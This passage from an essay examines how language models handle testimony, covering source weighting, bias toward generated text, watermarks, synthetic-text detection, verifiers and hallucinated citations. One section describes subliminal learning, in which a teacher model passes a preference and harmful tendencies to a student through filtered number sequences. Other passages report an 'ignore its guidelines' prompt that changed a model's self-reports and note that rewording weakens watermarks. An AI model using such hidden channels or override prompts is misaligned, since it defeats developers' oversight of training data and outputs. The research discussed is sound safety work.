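Goldman's argument about followers implies that a repeated table from the same user should add nothing, while a second user might add something if he had learned the information independently. The models instead responded strongly to the repeated text and only weakly to the addition of a second user. An instruction to disregard repetition helped but usually didn't restore the original ranking. Fine-tuning one small model and prompting it about credibility removed up to 79 percent of the effect.

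These models had to pick an answer without reasoning step by step, and the largest had 72 billion weights. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including several commercial ones, in nearly 670,000 trials. They asked a model for a number, such as the percentage of Americans who viewed God as a judge in 1973. Then they told it that a particular news site gave a figure, which was usually wrong by a factor of two or three, and asked again.

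The team had reliability ratings for all 132 sites. When two sites of different reliability gave the same figure, the models changed their answer more for the more reliable site only 51 or 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. A site's popularity had about twice as much influence as its reliability, though both effects were tiny. The results were similar when the team told two of the models that a web search had confirmed the site's claim.

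The models' ignorance about the sites explains only part of this. When the team asked the models to rate each site before answering again, their ratings correlated with the published ones at 0.41. How much they then changed their answers correlated with their own ratings at 0.46. So the models had some information about which sites were good, and used it much more when asked to rate the sites first.

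Larger and newer models were better at keeping a correct answer and rejecting false figures. GPT-5 kept 92 percent of its correct answers, compared with 53 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But the larger and newer models were no better at telling good sites from bad ones. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5, the strongest of the 13 on these measures, and current models may do better. The models also used outside figures best on subjects they already had good information about, which helps little with an obscure subject such as a small bridge.

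The two studies are compatible if models respond to broad signs of status, such as "government" or a large readership, and hardly at all to finer differences in accuracy. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, likewise found that preferences for particular outlets were a dominant factor in which news stories models selected. The team checked ten collections of training text and found that the models' rankings didn't simply follow how often an outlet's name appeared near the phrase "journalistic standards".

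A model may draw on an untrustworthy source even when explicitly warned about it. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), models had to summarise two sources and ignore the untrustworthy one. In one version, that source still influenced 43 percent of the summaries by Llama 3.3 70B and 24 percent of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro. People can also find it hard to forget what a source said when they know it is untrustworthy, but they can usually leave it out of a summary.

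### Whether synthetic pages have an advantage

Search software has to retrieve a synthetic page before the page can influence an answer. In *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content* (2024), Dai and colleagues had language models rewrite human-written passages while keeping their meaning. Search systems built on neural networks tended to rank the rewritten versions above the originals.

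Models can show a similar preference when both texts are in the context window. In *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024), Tan and colleagues gave models a generated passage and a retrieved one that supported different answers, and the models favoured the generated one. The researchers attribute this partly to generated passages resembling the question more closely. Retrieval systems also cut web pages into pieces, which can leave a human-written passage incomplete.

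If that is right, the advantage comes from how the text fits the question, and a person could write a page with the same advantage. But such text takes little effort to produce with a model. A website with the heading "When did the bridge close?" and a one-line answer could be chosen over the council's notice, which may put the date in the third paragraph under the name of a road. Both studies are from 2024, and newer search systems may behave differently.

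### Judging a speaker from a record

The best evidence that models can assess a speaker comes from *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026). In its third experiment, two men in an invented village, Oren and Teo, forecast the river level each week. The prompt shows 20 weeks of results, in which one man was right 18 times and the other 10. The model then rates claims from 0 to 100. The table shows how much higher it rated a claim when the better forecaster endorsed it.

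| Model | New river forecasts | Natural causes | Spiritual causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 24.5 | 0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8 | 22.7 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 20.2 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.2 | 30.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.1 | 18.2 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

The claims about causes came in pairs, such as one attributing a summer fever to goat pens and another attributing it to spirits of the burial ground. Five of the six models gave the better forecaster more credit on goat pens and little or none on spirits. Fricker would approve of the general idea, since she wants hearers to judge speakers on particular subjects, but she might ask why skill at forecasting river levels makes a man an authority on fevers at all.

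Low ratings for spirits could also have hidden an effect, so Guan repeated the experiment with the model playing a villager in a place where spirits exist. The gap remained in four of the five models and vanished in Qwen. Every model also gave a forecaster's record less weight on natural causes if he attributed his forecasts to a river spirit instead of a marked post in the water, even though the record was the same.

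The other two experiments tested how the models responded to a speaker's role and to an admission of ignorance. People in 24 countries had rated meaningless New Age statements 0.64 points higher on a seven-point scale when they came from a scientist than when they came from a spiritual leader. The models mostly favoured the spiritual leader. When Guan rewrote the statements in the vocabulary of physics, without making them any more meaningful, most of the models' ratings favoured the scientist. The models seem to have given higher ratings when the wording suited the speaker.

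In the remaining experiment, the models answered as particular survey participants and were told that a trusted expert had called the mechanism behind a belief "a mystery". This worked as a defeater for scientific beliefs, lowering confidence by 1.0 to 1.6 points. Confidence in religious beliefs barely moved, though the real participants had lost 0.6 points. Because the models were predicting how someone else would react, this is weaker evidence about how they treat testimony themselves.

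The study used only eight pairs of causes and two statements of each kind. It still shows that most of these models can use a speaker's track record when the prompt includes it, though people who ask about bridges seldom include it.

### Influence without a claim

Weighing sources doesn't help a model when the text contains no claim to weigh. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything else and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent. Number sequences from a teacher fine-tuned to write insecure code also passed on a tendency to give harmful answers, even after the team removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

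The effect depended on the teacher and student starting from the same or nearly the same weights, and it generally failed between different base models. The student also had to train on the numbers, since putting them in its context window didn't work.

A simplified calculation shows why the starting point matters. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting weights by a small change Δ, and let J record how each output would change with each weight. On the training inputs, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one small step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between this and the teacher's change is

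Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η|JΔ|²

which can't be negative. So imitating the teacher on any inputs, including strings of numbers, moves the student towards the teacher or leaves it no further away in that direction. Cloud and colleagues proved a more general version. If the student starts from different weights, its J is different and the guarantee disappears.

None of this is testimony, because nobody has told the student that owls are best. The numbers contain no claims, and a person who read them would learn nothing about owls. So there is no statement for a reductionist to check against the speaker's record or for an anti-reductionist to accept by default. The numbers are more like the muddy boots in the hall, except that people can see mud and can't see a preference for owls in the numbers.

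In the experiments, models passed on general tendencies, which doesn't show that a specific date could be passed on this way. Because the effect requires matching weights, ordinary web pages, which come from many models, pose less danger. The danger is greater for a developer who trains a new model on the output of another model with the same base. Checking every sentence for accuracy wouldn't be enough, because the developer would also need to know which model wrote the data.

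### Whose name a model gives

Soon after DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, users noticed that it sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT. DeepSeek has said that the web pages in its training data included many answers from OpenAI's models. A simple explanation is that those answers often had "ChatGPT" after "I am", and the model learned to write the same thing. The mistake suggests that the training text included another model's output, but doesn't show how it got there. A model that names itself correctly may also have learned from such output, because a developer can easily train it to give the right name.

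*Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) sets two conditions for treating a model's statement about itself as testimonial evidence. Under the reference condition, "I" must refer to the system that produced the statement. Under the causation condition, the state described must have helped produce the statement. A recording of someone saying "it's raining" fails the causation condition as a report of today's weather, even if it is raining today.

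Šekrst applied these conditions to statements about consciousness, using small models from the Pythia and OLMo 2 families, whose developers had published the training text. Šekrst counted how often certain phrases appeared in the text. "As an AI language model" never occurred in the 383 billion tokens of Pythia's training text. It occurred about 0.3 times per billion tokens in a dataset that closely matches OLMo's pretraining text, and about 2,660 times per billion in the example conversations that OLMo's developers used for fine-tuning.

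Before fine-tuning, the models failed the reference condition. When asked whether they were conscious, they continued the text as a human character or wrote about a fictional chatbot. The finished OLMo model did write as an AI, but its answers changed with the prompt. It denied being conscious in 23 of 25 replies to a plain question. When prompted to ignore its guidelines, it said it was conscious in 19 of 25 replies. When asked for a diary entry as itself, it described a human day in 24 of 25 entries.

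Šekrst calls the causation condition "not met" rather than refuted, because tracing a sentence to its training text doesn't prove that no inner state of the finished model contributed to it. The same applies to denials of consciousness as to claims of it, as Petruzella also argued. The models had at most 1.4 billion weights, and other researchers have found that some larger models can occasionally report on concepts inserted into their internal activity.

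The two conditions give a clearer result for names. When DeepSeek-V3 output "I am ChatGPT", the sentence did not depend on the fact that DeepSeek had built it, and the "I" came from text about a different system. If a developer fine-tunes a model to give its correct name, however, the developer knows what it built and would have chosen another name for another model. The true name then has the right kind of cause, and a user can learn it from the model much as she would from a label on a machine. Nobody at the company is in a position to train the model to report its feelings correctly in the same way.

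### Neither kind of hearer

During training, a model is closest to Reid's credulous young children. Implicit meta-learning is a weak version of the suspicion that children acquire with experience, and it falls well short of Fricker's monitoring. The model doesn't fit Burge's account either, because a hearer who trusts by default has to be able to withdraw that trust, and a model that keeps no record of where it learned a date can't do so when the source turns out to be bad.

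Once a source is in the context window, models can weigh it as reductionists require if the prompt includes the speaker's record or asks the model to rate the source first. Otherwise, relevance, popularity and repetition influence them too much. Suppose three websites have copied "15 May" from one another, while the council's notice gives 14 May. In training, the copied date counts three times. If model B instead retrieves all four pages, the evidence suggests that the copies could still outweigh the notice, even though the notice has the word "council" at the top.

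## What can reconnect a chain to the facts

A reader who suspects that three websites copied "15 May" from one another can try to trace the date back to someone who saw the barriers, or she can compare it with a good record. A chain of testimony might therefore need a record of its links, a check on its content, or both. Religious scholars and courts had to decide which of these to require long before language models existed.

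### Naming every link

A hadith is a report of something the Prophet Muhammad said or did. It comes with an isnad, a list of the people who passed it on, in the form "A told me that B told him that C heard the Prophet say". In the first centuries of Islam, people invented many hadiths to support a faction or a legal opinion, and scholars responded by examining the chains.

Ibn al-Salah gave the standard definition of a sound hadith in his thirteenth-century *Introduction to the Science of Hadith*. It must come through an unbroken chain of upright and accurate transmitters. It must also not conflict with better-attested reports or have a hidden defect. To apply this test, scholars compiled biographical dictionaries of transmitters, with their dates, teachers, travels and reputations. If one man died before the next was born, the chain was broken. Scholars also distrusted transmitters who hid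 gaps by saying "from so-and-so" when they hadn't heard the report directly from that person.

Model B's "according to local news reports" is even vaguer, because it names nobody. To satisfy a hadith critic, model B would have to name the website, model A, the newspaper, the reporter and the woman beside the bridge. The critic would then look each one up. The closest thing to a biography that model A could have is that version's test results on that kind of question. The critic would also check where chains meet, and would count three websites that all relied on model A as one route.

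This method suits local reductionists, who want evidence about each speaker, and defenders of the transmission view, who want the chain to begin with somebody who knew. But someone who invents a report can also invent a chain for it. The historian Joseph Schacht argued in 1950 that later jurists had extended many isnads backwards by attributing their own opinions to ever earlier authorities. Harald Motzki and others have since traced some hadiths to earlier dates than Schacht allowed. To test the chains, they had to examine the content of the reports and check whether the wording varies along the branches as it would if people had really passed the report on.

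### Calling the witness

Common-law courts would rather hear from the original speaker than judge how reliable each retelling is. The US Federal Rules of Evidence define hearsay as a statement made outside the current trial or hearing that a party offers to prove that what it says is true. Courts exclude hearsay unless an exception applies, and a report of a report needs an exception for each layer. The main reason is that the original speaker may have misperceived, misremembered or lied, and a lawyer can't cross-examine someone who isn't there.

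Suppose the shopkeeper by the bridge sues for compensation. The woman can testify that she saw the barriers on 14 May, but the newspaper article is hearsay if he offers it to prove the date. Model B's answer is harder to classify, because under the American rules only a person can make a hearsay statement. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeals court held that a map marker Google Earth had placed automatically wasn't hearsay. That ruling wouldn't help the shopkeeper much, because Google Earth calculated the marker's position from coordinates, while model B's date depends on what people said. In 2025 the federal judiciary published for comment a proposed rule that would hold machine output to the reliability standard for expert testimony when a party offers it without an expert.

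A court could probably admit the council's notice under the exception for public records, which rests on officials' duty to record things accurately. English civil courts are more flexible. Under the Civil Evidence Act 1995, they admit hearsay and then decide how much weight to give it, considering, among other things, whether the party could have called the original speaker as a witness and whether the statement passed through several people. Their approach is closer to what a chatbot's user needs, since she can't call witnesses and only has to decide how much to believe.

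The hearsay rule fits the assurance view well because it favours a person who takes an oath and answers questions. Questioning model B is no substitute, because the model never saw the bridge and may change a correct answer under pressure.

### Labels and watermarks

A provenance label is a technical version of the isnad. Under the C2PA standard, which Adobe, Microsoft and other companies developed, software records who made a file and how they changed it, then adds a digital signature. Anyone can check the signature, which no longer matches if someone alters the file. This makes a chain harder to forge, but a signed file can still contain errors. The label also disappears when someone pastes the words into a new page.

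A watermark is part of the wording itself. In the scheme that Kirchenbauer and colleagues described in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), software uses the preceding token to choose part of the vocabulary as "green" before the model generates each new one. It then makes green tokens slightly more likely. A detector that knows the rule counts them and calculates

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

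where T is the number of tokens, G is how many are green, and γ is the green share of the vocabulary. If γ is one half and 130 of 200 tokens are green, z is about 4.2. Ordinary text would score that high only about once in 90,000 times.

Google DeepMind tested its watermark on nearly 20 million Gemini answers and reported in 2024 that users rated watermarked answers about as highly as unmarked ones. Watermarks can also leave a trace in a model trained on the marked text. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Sander and colleagues detected this trace when only 5 percent of a model's fine-tuning data was watermarked, though they needed access to the model's weights.

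Xie and Hu mention proposals to use watermarks to filter synthetic text out of training data. But a watermark works only if the model's developer adds it, and rewording the text weakens it. A short answer such as "14 May" can't carry a watermark if the model has no other correct tokens to choose from.

An anti-reductionist should like labels and watermarks most, because they show readers which pages no longer deserve default trust. How much they help depends on how many developers use them. In the earlier example, 60 percent of the local news summaries were synthetic and 19 percent of all the dates were wrong. If readers discard every marked page, the error rate among the rest falls to about 6 percent when nine-tenths of synthetic pages are marked, but only to 14 percent when half are. The retired engineer with the accurate blog would regain readers' trust in the first case but probably not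 in the second.

### Detecting synthetic text without a label

Most synthetic text on the web has no label, so developers who want to avoid it have to guess from the words. Myakala and colleagues designed SynthSentry to assess a whole collection before anyone trains on it. It measures how varied the vocabulary is, how steeply frequency drops from common phrases to rare ones, and how much three small language models' predictability scores for each document differ. Such scores tend to differ less for text that a model wrote.

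SynthSentry then compares the collection with human text from before language models were common:

s = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

Here f contains the three measurements and μ their averages in the human text. Σ describes how much they normally vary, separately and together. With a single measurement, s would be the number of standard deviations from the average. The developer sets the threshold by scoring other samples of human text and choosing a level that few of them exceed.

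The results are mixed, and every test was tiny. On 36 small collections with known synthetic shares, the score's ranking had a correlation of 0.93 with the true ranking, but vocabulary alone did better, at 0.97. The synthetic text in that test consisted of repetitive, hand-written templates, which made it easy to detect by vocabulary. On text from four small models, SynthSentry scored a synthetic document higher than a clean one between 82 and 96 percent of the time, even with no related model on the scoring panel. A crude threshold wrongly flagged 21 percent of clean legal, clinical and encyclopedic documents, against a target of 5 percent. Setting the threshold on separate samples reduced this to about 4 percent.

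The most useful result is that filtering out too much suspicious text can remove facts too. The team hid eight invented facts in a collection that was 70 percent synthetic, then removed the most suspicious batches and fine-tuned a model on the rest. Removing up to 60 percent of the batches did no harm. At 75 percent, the filter had started to delete the documents that contained the facts, and two or three of the eight were lost. A developer with a real collection doesn't know how much of it is synthetic, and so doesn't know when to stop removing batches.

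Even a perfect detector would remove model A's accurate summary and keep a newspaper article with the wrong date.

### Keeping only what passes a test

A verifier checks the content instead. Suppose a share q of a model's answers is right, and the verifier keeps a share t of the right answers and a share f of the wrong ones. A more general version of Iizuka's formula gives the share of right answers among those it keeps:

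qt / (qt + (1 − q)f)

If 60 percent of a model's outputs are correct, and a verifier accepts 90 percent of the correct ones and 5 percent of the wrong ones, about 96 percent of the accepted outputs are correct. If the verifier accepts 70 percent of the wrong ones, because it makes many of the same mistakes as the model, only 66 percent of the accepted outputs are correct. The verifier helps to the extent that it accepts correct outputs more often than wrong ones, which is the same point Goldman makes about followers.

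Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of filtering in *Beyond Model Collapse*. They analysed a simple classification problem, then trained transformers to compute eigenvalues (numbers that describe a matrix) and language models to summarise news. The models did worse at both tasks when they trained on unfiltered synthetic data. Filtering the data with even an imperfect verifier could prevent this, provided the verifier was good enough at separating right outputs from wrong ones.

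In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi and colleagues (2025) proved for linear regression that repeated filtering with an imperfect verifier helps at first but eventually pulls the model towards the answers the verifier favours. Suppose bridge closures average 20 days and the verifier favours answers near 22. A model whose estimate starts at 26 will improve, but one whose estimate starts at 20.5 will get worse. Myakala and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper by Song, Cai and Zhao, *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, as evidence that code models degrade when they train repeatedly on their own output.

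A proof checker avoids this problem because it applies fixed rules to every step, regardless of who wrote the proof or what they had read. A person who relies on the checker still has to trust a fairly small program and make sure that the formal statement means what she thinks it means, but she doesn't have to take anyone's word for the proof. Running a program on test cases also provides evidence that doesn't depend on testimony, though only about the cases tried. When a developer trains model B on model A's checked proofs, the chain of testimony starts over at each proof.

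Checking a claim with a second language model doesn't guarantee a connection to the facts, because the two models may make the same mistake. Kim and colleagues (2025) compared the mistakes of hundreds of models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test results, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. The errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even when different companies had built them. If model A learned "15 May" from three websites, a judge model trained on the same websites will probably approve that date. The judge would do better with the council's notice in its context window, but the connection to the facts would then come from the notice rather than from the second model.

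A reductionist should prefer this remedy. Lackey's statement view also supports it, because filtered training can make a model's statements reliable even if nobody can say where each one came from.

### Checking references

Software can cheaply check whether a cited work exists, which is true of few other factual questions in ordinary prose. In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) describe RefChecker, which looks up each reference in several databases and searches the web for any it can't find. One large run cost about four cents a paper. They found that roughly one in twenty papers accepted by reviewers at two leading 2025 conferences, NeurIPS and USENIX Security, had at least two references that were probably hallucinated.

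Checks that take little effort also raise many false alarms. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tried five tools on 104 references that they had checked by hand. Of these, 33 were fabricated or seriously wrong and 71 were sound.

| Tool | Bad references caught (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
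| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

The references came from only three documents, and some false alarms arose because the software misread PDFs or the databases had gaps. But false alarms matter more when fakes are rare. At the rate Zhao and colleagues estimated for arXiv, 10,000 references would include about 39 fakes. A tool that caught 38 of them and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the real references would produce about 100 false alarms, so someone has to check each flagged reference before punishing an author.

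In May 2026, the preprint server arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors whose submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check a language model's output, such as a hallucinated reference. According to The Next Web, a section chair must confirm each ban and authors can appeal. 404 Media quotes Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, as explaining that "we can't trust anything in the paper". Hadith critics reasoned similarly about a transmitter they had caught lying.

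arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that the site finds suspect papers with a detection algorithm and through readers' complaints. Some banned authors will also have to get papers, typically three, through peer review before arXiv lifts all restrictions. arXiv usually holds every co-author responsible, which is the remedy an assurance theorist would choose. The rule makes a named person answerable for the references and gives them a reason to check, though it doesn't trace or test anything itself.

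There is no good evidence yet that the ban has reduced fake references. The audit by Zhao and colleagues stopped in August 2025, well before the ban. At that point, papers that moderators rejected had hallucinated references at 4.5 times the rate of accepted papers, but most of the fake references still got through. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reported that research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that anyone could police it at scale.

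In October arXiv also limited each author to two new papers a month. The Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 (2026), relaying a report in *Nature*, gives 40,000 submissions for September, and Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) gives 42,000 for October. Those totals don't show whether the papers' references got better or worse. Researchers could find out by repeating the audit on papers from before and after May 2026 and comparing arXiv with a server that has no such ban.

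Checking references before publication can catch citations to works that don't exist. Badalova and Mayr report that ACL 2026, a leading conference on language technology, checked the final versions of accepted papers and found such citations in more than 100 of them. Some computing education conferences and journals now reject submissions with fabricated references before review, according to *Testing Our Foundations* (2026).

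Large publishers have moved more slowly. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that Taylor & Francis sends papers back to their authors if they contain suspect references, and usually rejects those with more than a few. PLOS was still exploring its options, and Springer Nature had told Retraction Watch much the same in March. By February 2026, publishers had taken no action on over 98 percent of the papers in which the *Lancet* audit found fabricated references.

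Two former editors of leading medical journals want publishers to retract every paper with a hallucinated reference. Maxim Topaz, who led the audit, would correct a paper if the fake reference is incidental. Of the affected papers, 91 percent had only one or two fake references. Topaz's position is more reasonable, because a fake reference is strong evidence that nobody checked the reference list but only weak evidence that the experiment went wrong.

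Authors can also use tools that make references hard to invent. The librarian Aaron Tay explains that some academic search tools retrieve real papers, give them labels such as R1 and R2, and have the model cite the labels. Ordinary code then rejects any label that doesn't match a retrieved paper. Tay checked 100 references from two such tools, Consensus and Undermind, and found none that were invented. Web search alone isn't enough, since *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that models with search still made up citations.

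The code check depends on an index that lists only real works, but Zhao and colleagues found that Google Scholar already lists works that exist only in other papers' references. The check also cannot determine whether a real paper supports the sentence that cites it, which is the problem Greenberg found among the papers on muscle disease.

### Past events and local facts

Zhao and colleagues call science arguably the best case for catching hallucinations, because the factual claims in a policy memo or a clinical note have no equivalent of a citation index. Neither does the date of a bridge closure. No program can derive the date, and nobody can observe the closure after the bridge reopens. Anyone checking it has to rely on the council's notice, the newspaper article, people's memories, and perhaps a dated photograph.

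A record of the links is most useful for claims like the bridge's date, which the user can't check directly as she could a proof. She needs the chain to find out whom to ask. If each step is 95 percent accurate, a link to the newspaper that cuts the chain from four reports to two raises the chance that the date is right from 83 percent to about 90 percent, by Laplace's two-answer formula. The link must work, though, and the article must contain what model B attributes to it.

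Developers could preserve more of these records than they do. A company that has web pages rewritten for training could keep the address of the original page and the phrase "a resident told the paper". Even so, model B wouldn't have Reynolds's corrective control over this date, because someone would still have to ring the council, and few people will do that for a closure that no longer affects them. If the council has thrown away its notice and the newspaper has taken down its article, the user will have to find the woman who lives beside the bridge.
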